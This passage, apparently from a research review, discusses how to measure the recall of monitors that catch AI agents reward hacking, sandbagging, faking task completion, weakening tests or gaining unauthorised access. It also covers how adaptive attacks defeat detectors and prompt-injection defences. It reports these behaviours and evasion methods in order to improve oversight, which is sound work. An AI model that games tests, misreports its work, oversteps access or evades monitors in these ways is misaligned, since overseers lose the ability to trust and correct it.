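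Most of this evidence still concerns prompted cases, because the instructions told the agent to make the tests pass by any means necessary. The best detector combined internal activity with features of the finished files and caught 99% of these shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. The remaining question is how well the detector works when nobody encourages the agent to cheat.

Jiang and colleagues first removed the phrase about any means necessary from the instructions for the version with editable tests. The agent still took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs, slightly more than before. Without retraining, six detectors caught 76% to 96% of these shortcuts, compared with 68% to 97% of the prompted ones. They also flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of honest runs, more than the intended 1%, which will have raised their recall a little. Even so, the results show no sign of a large drop in recall. But the instructions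 still described passing the tests as the agent's only goal, so these shortcuts were only somewhat less prompted.

When the tests were read-only, more neutral instructions reduced shortcuts from 22% of runs to 0.9%. The same detectors caught 70% to 86% of the 37 remaining shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of honest runs. They had caught at least 97% of the prompted shortcuts that passed the read-only tests. The decline in detection looks real, but the margin of error with 37 cases is about 13 points, and only about half of those cases passed the tests.

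One probe detected shortcuts that reinforcement learning had strengthened, with an AUROC of 0.989 on 3,463 solutions that models wrote during training on the read-only problems. Wording doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high score. In the read-only test set, 93% of the prompted shortcuts came with a code comment disclosing them, as one might expect from an agent with permission to cheat. But the AUROC was still 0.980 on the solutions from reinforcement learning that contained no telltale words such as "hardcode" or "expected". However, these models had also received permission to cheat, and many had trained with a penalty from some monitor.

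The hardest test used a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning on simpler programming tasks under ordinary instructions. Jiang and colleagues ran its solutions through Qwen3-8B and applied two probes without retraining them. One had an AUROC of 0.917 and the other 0.634. The lower-scoring probe had done best in cross-validation on the original training data, so choosing a monitor by its score on prompted cases would have selected the worse one.

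This test changed the task, the model that wrote the code and the origin of the hacks at once. The hacked and honest solutions also came mostly from different versions of the model, which could have made them easier or harder to tell apart. The result shows that transfer can fail badly, but not that the difference between prompted and learned hacks caused the failure.

A separate experiment suggests that the kind of hack matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues removed one kind at a time from the training data of the probe that had transferred badly. Here are its AUROCs on the kind that was missing:

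| Kind of hack | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with tests | 0.968 | 0.764 |
| Hard-coding answers | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Special treatment of visible inputs | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Hard-coding is similar to giving visible inputs special treatment, so a detector given examples of one can recognize the other fairly well. Neither is much like deleting a test.

### Settings where nobody suggests the hack

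*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) released three settings in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to hack without any prompt that describes or encourages it. The hacks therefore contain no leftover wording from such prompts, and other researchers can repeat the training to get new natural cases.

The first setting uses programming problems. The prompt names the function that will test the answer, but doesn't say that the model can replace it. If the answer defines a function with that name, the model's version runs instead of the real one. In all ten unmonitored training runs on the standard set of problems, the model came to rely on this flaw. On easier problems, it did so in 60% of runs.

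Hacks are easy to label here. An answer is a hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones. This rule catches every way of exploiting the flaw. The model found several, including writing tests that checked nothing and adjusting tests to fit a wrong answer. The rule can't identify a hack that uses a different flaw.

In the second setting, the model answers medical questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, so it learns to flatter. In the third, it writes short biographies and gets credit for detail, so it learns to invent facts. Neither behaviour leaves an obvious trace, such as a replaced function, so a monitor has to judge the content.

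Wong and colleagues trained a probe for each setting on existing datasets about related behaviour. In the biography setting, the probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training dataset but only about 30% of the hacks the model learned. Of these studies, this is the clearest case where recall on stand-ins overstated recall on learned exploits. The drop has at least two possible causes. The datasets may not have closely resembled the model's hacks, and the runs appear to have used the probe's verdicts as part of the training signal, so the model may also have learned to evade the probe.

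The same complication affects most of their results, because they were mainly interested in using monitors to prevent hacking during training. Four language models used as monitors had similar accuracy before a model trained against them, but some lost much more accuracy than others during that training.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher initial accuracy. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, and training can shift the mix of hacks towards the kinds the monitor misses. When that happens, its average recall at the start of training is a poor predictor of its recall at the end.

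They also trained a probe on real hacks from three unmonitored runs. When used as a penalty, this probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, whereas most runs with the original probe still ended in hacking. This suggests that learned hacks are better training material than stand-ins. But they measured whether hacking took hold, not the probe's recall.

### Where the labels come from

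Synthetic benchmarks avoid some of the difficulty of labelling. The transcripts in TRACE, one of the datasets that Quan and colleagues used, are synthetic, so whoever generates one can decide in advance which hack it should contain. The monitors' lower recall on TRACE and MALT showed that such transcripts can still be hard to classify, but they may be hard for reasons that don't apply to learned hacks.

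With real agents, someone has to work out afterwards whether the agent took a shortcut. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, combines hidden tests with outside judgments and checks its automatic methods against human review. Hidden tests alone are not enough, because an honest program may fail them through an ordinary bug, and a program with a shortcut may pass them. In the read-only part of HackTrace, 150 runs contained a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

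HackTrace also shows that filtering runs before labeling them can miss many shortcuts. At first, Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to judge only runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them, and they skipped very short solutions. In a random sample of 1,000 skipped runs with editable tests, they found shortcuts in 104. In nearly all of these, the agent had deleted all or most of the test file's contents and written no solution. Judging every run in the affected groups added 8,413 positive examples. Afterwards, a human reviewer who couldn't see the labels agreed with them on 97% of 305 runs, though a language model helped the reviewer read the code.

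### The missing comparison

Transfer from artificial to learned exploits worked best when the developers already knew which exploits would appear, generated examples of them on the same kind of task, and tested on hacks that were explicit in the reasoning or code. It was much less reliable when the task or the kind of hack changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result is more encouraging for a developer who knows about a flaw but can't fix it in time than for one worried about flaws that nobody has found.

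Even the successful case doesn't fully establish whether a self-generated test predicts recall. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their detector caught every learned hack, but not what share of Claude's held-out hacks it caught at the same alarm threshold. If it caught 90% of Claude's hacks, a developer relying on them would have underestimated the detector's recall. Jiang and colleagues report results on both prompted and learned hacks, but the hacks learned under ordinary instructions came from a different model on different tasks. In the biography experiment, the model may have been adapting to the probe.

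None of these studies forecasts a monitor's recall and then checks the forecast with other conditions held equal. In such a test, one team would write attacks without knowing the training environment's flaws, fix the monitor and its threshold, and record the monitor's recall on held-out attacks. Another team would then train the model without using the monitor's verdicts, find the hacks by an independent method, and measure the monitor's recall on them, separately for the kinds the first team had and had not anticipated.

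Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite *Do Prompt-Elicited Trajectories Reflect Training-Time Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, as one piece of evidence that transfer depends on the behaviour, the context and changes to the model.

The experiment would need only about 200 independent attacks of each sort to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu already had 278 hacked responses from a single model. Finding hacks that neither team had thought of would be harder than collecting enough attacks.

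## Finding real cases to test a monitor on

Natural cases avoid some of the problems with self-generated attacks. They contain no leftover instructions to misbehave, and nobody has to ask whether the agent was only doing as it was told. But developers can only test a monitor on cases someone has found. If the easiest cases to find are also the easiest to flag, measured recall will be too high.

Let m be the probability that the monitor flags a particular harmful transcript, and s the probability that the search for test cases finds it. Then, on average,

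recall on found cases = true recall + cov(m, s) / average of s

Recall on the found cases is too high if the search and the monitor tend to succeed on the same transcripts, which makes the covariance cov(m, s) positive. It is too low if the search mostly finds cases that the monitor misses, which makes the covariance negative. It is unbiased only if m and s are uncorrelated.

### METR's hand-checked runs

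METR built MALT because it had started using language-model monitors to check its own evaluations of AI models, but had no confirmed examples to test them on. The dataset, released in October 2025, has 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks:

| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 103 |
| Other natural behaviour, such as giving up early | 81 |
| Prompted sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 |
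| Harmless, reviewed by hand | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not reviewed | 8,229 |

(Some natural runs have more than one label, so the numbers add up to slightly more than the total.)

To find the natural reward hacks, METR's staff looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and had a model classify some of the transcripts. A person then reviewed each hack before it went into the MALT dataset. The review makes the labels trustworthy, but all three search methods are more likely to find obvious cases. MALT would probably not include a hack that raised the score only a little, involved none of the keywords and looked legitimate to a language model.

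We can roughly estimate how much the search missed. METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed runs have the wrong label, which would be nearly 500 runs. The reviewed part of the dataset contains only about 171 runs with natural behaviour of any kind. If the 6% is right, the search found about a quarter of the natural cases. The missed cases may well be milder, so the search may have missed a smaller share of the reward hacks. METR warns that the frequency of each label doesn't meaningfully measure how common the behaviour is.

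METR searched for natural sandbagging but found no clear examples, so it produced some with prompts. It told the model, for instance, to make deliberate mistakes or refuse certain kinds of task without revealing this in its code or answers. All of these runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed such instructions more consistently than the other models METR tried and whose raw reasoning was available. Prompting models to reward hack did not work very well, so the prompted and natural parts of MALT mostly cover different behaviours.

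The model often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task. METR had a second model rewrite only those passages, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the reasoning from every run, including harmless ones, through the same editor so that the editing would not set the prompted runs apart. A check of 100 runs found no incorrect edits.

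This was a careful way to remove an artefact, but the agent still openly writes that it wants to commit sabotage. The monitors depended on that openness to detect sandbagging, and became noticeably worse at it when METR hid the agent's reasoning from them. Their performance on reward hacking hardly changed, though few of the reward hacks had visible reasoning to hide.

METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best monitors had a recall of 87% on reward hacking, which occurred naturally, and 78% on sandbagging, which was prompted. These figures don't establish that natural cases are easier to catch than prompted ones, because the two behaviours also differ. A reward hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or actions, whereas sandbagging can look exactly like an honest failure. That could explain the whole gap, even if prompting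 has no effect or makes cases easier to catch. The reward hacking figure also has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points because it is based on only 103 runs.

METR's monitors also failed to flag a few obvious reward hacks that staff found by other methods. One monitor gave a blatant hack the lowest possible score, with an explanation that the agent had not cheated. Monitors can miss even conspicuous cases, so a second search method can reveal failures that a review of flagged cases would not.

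METR warns that accuracy on MALT may overestimate monitors' real performance, because the prompted examples are often obvious and models might learn to hide their intentions better. It considers a good score neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

### Hacks inserted into research runs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, wanted examples of reward hacking by agents that do machine-learning research. Their agents rarely hacked when told not to, and the hacks that did occur fell into only a few types, such as making up results. Their benchmark, HackBench, therefore combines 41 runs containing natural hacks with 128 runs into which a model inserted a hack. The benchmark, released in October 2026, covers 13 research tasks, such as training a language model within a fixed computing budget.

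To find the natural hacks, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, screen each transcript split into eight pieces, and people then audited the results. They chose this setup because it had the highest recall of those they tried in a pilot study. Choosing by recall was sensible, but the benchmark still couldn't include any hack that GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked.

They made the other 128 examples in three steps:

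1. Take a real run by a research agent.
2. Choose a type of hack from a list of eight and have an open model, GLM-5.2, add commands that carry it out.
3. Have the same model change any later output that the new commands would have affected, and leave everything else alone.

Two other models then checked that the added commands were a hack and that the later output was consistent with them. People decided the cases where the models disagreed. As with inserted software bugs, this gives exact labels, but the agent that produced the original run was doing something else. The inserted command might be easier for a monitor to catch because it doesn't fit the surrounding work, or harder because the agent never wrote down a plan to cheat.

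The monitors had to list the commands that made up the hack. The median run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each run and averaged the results. For example, if a run has one hacking command and the monitor names it along with an innocent one, recall is 100%, precision is 50% and F1 is about 67. The best of the eight monitors, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.88, with a recall of 72.64% and a precision of 69.68%.

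These numbers aren't comparable with recall on whole transcripts, because a monitor could correctly flag a run and still identify the wrong command. All 169 runs contain a hack, so HackBench doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag a run without one.

HackBench could have provided a direct comparison of natural and inserted hacks, but Li and colleagues report only the combined scores. An average of 64.88 could come from scores of about 79 on the inserted hacks and 20 on the natural ones, or about 54 and 100, respectively.

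It is also hard to know how much the screening affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the monitors tested, may have had an advantage on the 41 natural hacks because it had already picked out all of them. It had the second-highest recall, but low precision left it with an F1 of only 52.99. But GLM-5.2, which wrote the inserted hacks, got the lowest score, 32.33.

### Checking only what the monitor flags

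Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. To measure a diagnostic test's recall, they need a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, to establish who is ill. If doctors mostly biopsy people who tested positive, they will confirm nearly all the illnesses that the test detects and few of those it misses, so its recall will look too high.

Monitoring creates this bias by default, because reviewers normally read only the transcripts that the monitor flagged. Every confirmed case is then one the monitor caught, so its measured recall is 100% even if it misses most attacks.

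Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts helps a developer estimate a monitor's recall, but not if the developer pools the harmful cases found there with the flagged ones. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 200 harmful transcripts, a recall of 40%. Reviewers read everything the monitor flagged and a random 5% of the rest. They confirm all 80 flagged cases and, on average, 6 of the 120 unflagged ones. The monitor flagged 80 of these 86 confirmed cases, so its recall appears to be 93%.

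More generally, if r is true recall and v is the share of unflagged transcripts that reviewers read, then

recall among confirmed cases = r / (r + v(1 − r))

Each confirmed case from the 5% sample should count as 20, so the estimated total is 80 + 6 × 20 = 200, and recall is again 40%. This works only because the reviewers picked the unflagged transcripts at random. If they had followed up on tips or keywords instead, we couldn't tell how many missed cases each of the six represented.

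The same bias can affect a search for incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest of them from April. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan missed a group of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Staff found this group in August while gathering material for an outside investigation, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

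The later search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again, but Claude read only the transcripts that passed a first filter for signs of internet access. The filter probably suits a search for harm done over the internet. A developer using such a search to measure recall would still have to read a random sample of the transcripts the filter rejected.

### Estimating how many cases nobody found

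Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish.

A developer can do the same with two ways of finding misbehaviour, such as a monitor and reports from staff. The share of the staff's cases that the monitor also flagged is an estimate of its recall. If the monitor finds a cases, staff find b, and c of these are the same, then

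estimated number of cases = a × b / c

The method assumes that a case the staff find is no more likely to be one that the monitor flags than any other case is. Here is an invented example in which that isn't true. There are 50 obvious cases and 100 subtle ones. The monitor catches 90% of the obvious cases and 15% of the subtle ones, while staff catch 70% and 5%. Within each kind, whether staff find a case has nothing to do with whether the monitor flags it. The average results are:

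| | All cases | Monitor flags | Staff find | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 45 | 35 | 31.5 |
| Subtle | 100 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 40 | 32.25 |

The monitor flags 32.25 of the 40 cases that staff find, or about 81%, but its true recall is 60 out of 150, or 40%. The formula gives an estimate of 60 × 40 / 32.25, or about 74 cases, which is about half the true total of 150. Both the monitor and the staff missed about 82 cases, nearly all of them subtle.

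The estimate goes wrong because the monitor and the staff are both much better at finding obvious cases. This is a risk whenever a company compares its monitor with staff reports, as OpenAI has done.

Applying the formula separately to each kind gives the right answers here, 50 (45 × 35 / 31.5) and 100 (15 × 5 / 0.75). This is difficult in practice because the developer would have to know what makes a case subtle and sort the cases accordingly. There would also be very few subtle cases to work with. Staff find only five in the example, and there is a 44% chance that the monitor flags none of them, in which case the formula divides by zero.

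The comparison can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose staff look mainly for the kinds of misbehaviour they think the monitor handles badly, and find 10% of the obvious cases and 40% of the subtle ones. The monitor flags an average of 10.5 of the resulting 45 cases, or 23%, well below its true recall of 40%. A list of cases that staff happened to notice at work is more likely to overstate the monitor's recall, while a list from a deliberate search for its weaknesses is more likely to understate it.

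With three or more search methods, a developer can check whether some of them tend to find the same cases, and adjust for this. For example, METR's keyword searches, score checks and model-assisted classification could have produced three separate lists of cases. Even after adjusting, the developer can't count cases that none of the methods could have found.

### Random audits

A developer can avoid these correlations by giving every transcript the same chance of review. The search probability s is then the same for every case, so its covariance with m is zero and recall on the found cases is a fair estimate. This assumes that reviewers recognise misbehaviour when they read it. If they also miss the subtle cases, the estimate will still be too high.

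Finding real cases by hand can take too much time. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, finding 50 cases takes about 500,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. With only 50 cases, the estimate of the monitor's detection rate could still have a margin of error of as much as 14 percentage points either way. Language models could do most of the reading, but they may make mistakes similar to the monitor's, which would again make the test set misleading.

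Sampling by score makes this cheaper. The developer sorts transcripts by how suspicious the monitor finds them, reviews a larger share of the suspicious ones, and gives each discovered case a weight to compensate. Here is an invented example with a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful, in which the monitor flags only the top group:

| Monitor's score | Transcripts | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful cases found |
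|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 40 | 22,500 | 10 |
| Low | 900,000 | 20 | 45,000 | 1 |

Reviewers read 77,500 transcripts and find 51 harmful ones. A random audit would have taken about 510,000 reviews to find as many. They read a quarter of the middle group and a twentieth of the low group, so the estimated number of harmful transcripts is 40 + 10 × 4 + 1 × 20, or 100. The monitor flagged 40 of them, so its estimated recall is 40%.

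However, the 51 cases give a less precise estimate than 51 cases from a purely random audit would, because a single case represents the whole low-scoring group. There is about a 36% chance that reviewers would find no harmful transcripts in that group, which would raise the recall estimate to 50%. If they found three, the estimate would fall to 29%. This approach is still better than spending the same 77,500 reviews on a purely random sample, which would find only about eight cases.

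How much work the method saves reviewers depends on whether the monitor's misses have higher scores than ordinary harmless transcripts. If most misses get the lowest score, as the blatant hack in METR's evaluation did, reviewers still have to search the lowest-scoring group, which is the largest. METR also found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the lowest and the highest, so there might be few transcripts with middle scores to sample.

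A developer could instead use a different monitor's scores to choose which transcripts to review. Bad scores would make the estimated number of harmful transcripts less precise, but the estimate would still be right on average as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of review.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

Random audits are much more practical for common misbehaviour. The search of 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts mentioned earlier gives some idea of how common the milder kinds are. The public part of its data came from *SWE-chat*, a growing collection of open-source developers' sessions that had about 6,000 when it was released.

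The researchers looked for two behaviours. In one, the agent makes its work sound better to the user than it is, for example by claiming that an incomplete task is finished. In the other, it weakens a check on its work, such as a test or a review, without permission. They called a case severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

Severe false reports occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions, and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%. At these rates, a developer would need to review only about 2,600 to 2,800 randomly chosen sessions to find 50 cases of either behaviour. The developer could then measure a monitor's recall on these behaviours fairly well, but a good result would not show that the monitor also catches rarer and more dangerous actions.

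These rates come from a language-model judge, Claude Opus 5, so they depend on what it can recognise. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the judge, tried them on 100 random sessions and revised them after checking the cases it had called severe. A second model then argued as strongly as it could for the agent's innocence in each severe case, and could overturn the verdict.

This procedure was mainly meant to prevent false accusations. It makes the severe cases more credible but provides much less evidence about cases the judge missed, although the researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of labels made by hand. They found lies by omission especially hard to detect, because someone has to check the entire transcript to establish that the agent left something out. A test set made from the judge's findings would probably contain too few of these lies, so a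 monitor based on a similar model might do well on it but miss many similar omissions in deployment.

Almost half of the severe cases in which agents weakened checks came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit code review rules that agents could break. If a developer turned these cases into a test set, nearly half of the result would depend on how the monitor handled that user's projects. Limiting the number of cases per user would help, as would reporting recall separately for the users with the most cases.

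Some labels remain debatable even after careful review. Without the full codebase, the researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. In some sessions the user saw the agent bypass a check and carried on, which might mean they approved. The researchers counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone provided strong evidence, so a test set of severe cases would leave out many ambiguous ones and might be too easy.

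### Back-testing on past incidents

Back-testing means running a monitor on past real incidents to see whether it would have flagged them. It needs no artificial attacks, and it tests the monitor on events a company definitely wants to catch. Anthropic did this in September 2026 as part of its assessment of the four incidents. All four happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The main analyses cover the three incidents Anthropic found first.

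The results varied between monitors. Anthropic had recently built monitors to block attempts to break out of a test environment, and these caught the behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but the incidents are not a very independent test of monitors designed to stop this kind of behaviour.

Classifiers that stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with Anthropic's models would have blocked all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. They were probably reacting to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, rather than to anything the model had done. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. This is much better evidence that the classifiers can detect the behaviour. But they also flag so much in legitimate cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic doesn't use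 them there.

Another classifier, which blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent, would have caught two of the three incidents. Anthropic's new offline monitors also caught two of them, but would have missed the one that worries the company most.

Three incidents are too few to estimate recall precisely. Catching two of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and even that range assumes the incidents are independent. These were not, because they all involved exercises from the same partner and the same kind of mistake. One incident consisted of four runs in which the model attacked the same target.

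A failed back-test is more informative than a successful one. If a monitor misses a serious incident, the developer knows about at least one real weakness, however few incidents were tested. If there were only three incidents and the monitor catches them all, the developer has ruled out only very low recall.

Past incidents also come from older models. The four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. To see how newer models would have behaved, Anthropic restarted the transcripts just before the harmful actions and let other models choose the next step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 100%. But in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

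A monitor's record on the old incidents may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on newer models, which misbehave in different situations and may also write and reason differently. The restarted transcripts are not a good substitute, because they consist almost entirely of another model's actions and so are off-policy for the newer model.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, in which models acted from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Simulations like this can give a developer many more examples, including some from newer models. But an automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke harmful behaviour, so a developer who tested a monitor on these runs would be using self-generated attacks again.

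## Attacks adapted to the monitor and the case for harsh tests

The attacks in a fixed test set, like past incidents, do not change in response to the monitor, but an attacker can study the monitor and change the attack. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for a particular defence, and a monitor that catches nearly everything in a fixed test set may miss many adaptive attacks. Some evaluators therefore make their test attacks as hard to catch as they can, hoping the monitor will do at least as well in deployment.

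### Average and worst-case miss rates

Let m(t) again be the probability that the monitor flags transcript t. For a fixed set of n attacks,

average miss rate = the sum of (1 − m(t)) over the n attacks, divided by n

An adversary doesn't draw attacks from a fixed set. Let A(K, B) be all the methods of attack open to an adversary with knowledge K of the monitor and a budget B of time and computing power, and let M(a) be the average miss rate on the transcripts that method a produces. Then

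worst-case miss rate = the largest M(a) for any method a in A(K, B)

The worst case cannot go down as K or B grows, because the adversary has more methods to choose from. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how much the attackers knew and how hard they tried.

This formula assumes that the adversary uses one method for every task. An adversary who can choose a different method for each task may do better, as in this invented example:

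| Miss rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Method B | 0% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Better method for each task | 30% | 24% | 6% | 20% |

The same thing happened when Griffin and colleagues tested an OpenAI monitor. Overall, the monitor missed 21% and 23% of attacks from their two most successful methods, but these methods succeeded on different tasks, and picking the better one for each of the five tasks would raise the miss rate to about 42%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because each combination of task and method had only 18 to 30 transcripts, and always picking the higher of two noisy figures exaggerates the result.

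The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average. Finding the worst case requires a search through all possible attacks, which nobody can complete. Apart from sampling error, the miss rate found by a search is a lower bound on the worst case, and a better search might find a higher one.

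### Repeated attempts

A low average miss rate can still be a problem if an attacker gets many tries. If the monitor misses a share p of attacks and the attacker makes k independent attempts, then

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a miss rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one miss, and 500 attempts give a 92% chance.

This assumes that getting caught doesn't end the attempts. If the company shuts the agent down for good after the first flag, the agent has to get its very first attempt past the monitor, and the chance is back to 0.5%. In between, suppose that each flag leads to a shutdown with probability s, and that the agent otherwise keeps trying for as long as it takes. The chance of at least one miss is then

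p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

If an agent keeps attacking until people act on a flag, a monitor with a 0.5% miss rate has about a 0.6% chance of missing an attack before then if people act on 90% of flags, 5% if they act on 10%, and 33% if they act on 1%. The monitor is equally good in all three cases. Offline monitoring increases the risk if many copies of an agent run at once, because 100 copies could all finish an attack before anyone reads the first flag.

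The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the monitor misses every attack on one task in 200 and catches every attack on the others. An agent that makes 100 attempts at a single random task has a 0.5% chance of getting any through, while an agent that tries 100 different tasks has about a 39% chance. An attacker who finds out which attempt succeeded can then simply repeat it, which raises the miss rate from the 0.5% average to close to 100%, near the worst case.

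### Broken defences in image classification

Researchers learned from work on image classifiers how much this matters. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though it looks unchanged to a person. Many teams proposed defences and reported good test results, but other researchers then broke those defences.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the closest parallel to monitoring, examines ten methods for detecting altered images. Many of the original evaluations had used weak, older attacks, and most had not properly tested attackers who knew about the detector. Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could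 train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors when they designed attacks for each one.

One of these detectors relied on an artefact. It recognised altered images of handwritten digits by their edge pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the originals but usually not in altered copies. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged.

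Another detector caught 60% of the altered images in the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They worked out why the attack had failed and changed their approach, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly reassuring result from an adaptive test. The detector did have some value, since evading it required larger changes to the images than evading any other detector did.

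Keeping a detector's details secret didn't help much. In one test, the attackers knew how the developers had trained the detector but had no access to the finished version. They trained their own copy on different images and developed attacks against it. These attacks worked on the real detector 98% of the time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly worked even if the attacker had full access to the classifier. Attackers usually calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made this calculation useless, but the classifier still made errors on slightly altered images that an attacker could find in other ways. The original tests had lacked attacks that could work with a missing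 or misleading gradient. With such attacks, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for attackers.

In one case, the developers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero. Another defence was supposed to keep accuracy at 80% under attack, but accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with the older method it added to. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the two defences that didn't interfere with the gradient. Their developers had trained the classifiers on adversarial examples and had claimed less for them.

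Athalye and colleagues also describe signs that a test is faulty. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, and an attacker allowed to change the image more should succeed more often. If either isn't true, the attacks probably aren't working properly. The same check would be useful for monitors. If a red team does worse after reading the monitor's instructions than before, it hasn't found its best attacks.

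In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues list the mistakes behind many such failures. Developers often left out a precise threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do). They also reused existing attacks without adapting them, or tested a defence on the same attack they had used to train it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the attackers' effort to see whether they succeed more often, and trying any new attack on a deliberately weak system to confirm that it works. But they warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on the list.

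Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one without needing new techniques. The developers' adaptive attacks had often copied attacks on earlier defences or used an objective that didn't quite match the attacker's goal.

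Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the thirteen defenses to survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. It combined a classifier with detectors for altered images. The developers' attack had tried to fool all the detectors at once, when it needed to fool only one. Correcting this small mistake reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate.

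Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no standard set of attacks can show whether a defence works, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops a given attack. They regard old attacks as a sanity check and think people have to design the important ones by hand for each defence. If the same is true of monitors, a monitor's good score on a public collection of attacks is weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who has studied it.

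### Defences for language models

The same pattern appears in defences against jailbreaks, which get a language model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including three of the four stand-alone detectors. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the twelve. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, on one small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, while the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

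The second comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive ones were too expensive to run on all of them, so the team used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which must account for some of the difference. The team's new defence did much better, keeping the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%. But the thirteen image defences also had good reported results against their developers' own adaptive attacks, so it would be sensible to wait until others have tried to break this one.

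These defences mostly read short pieces of text, while a monitor that reads an agent's entire run has more evidence, so the exact rates don't carry over to monitors. But the studies show that developers who used language models repeated a mistake already well known from image classification.

### The argument for harsh tests

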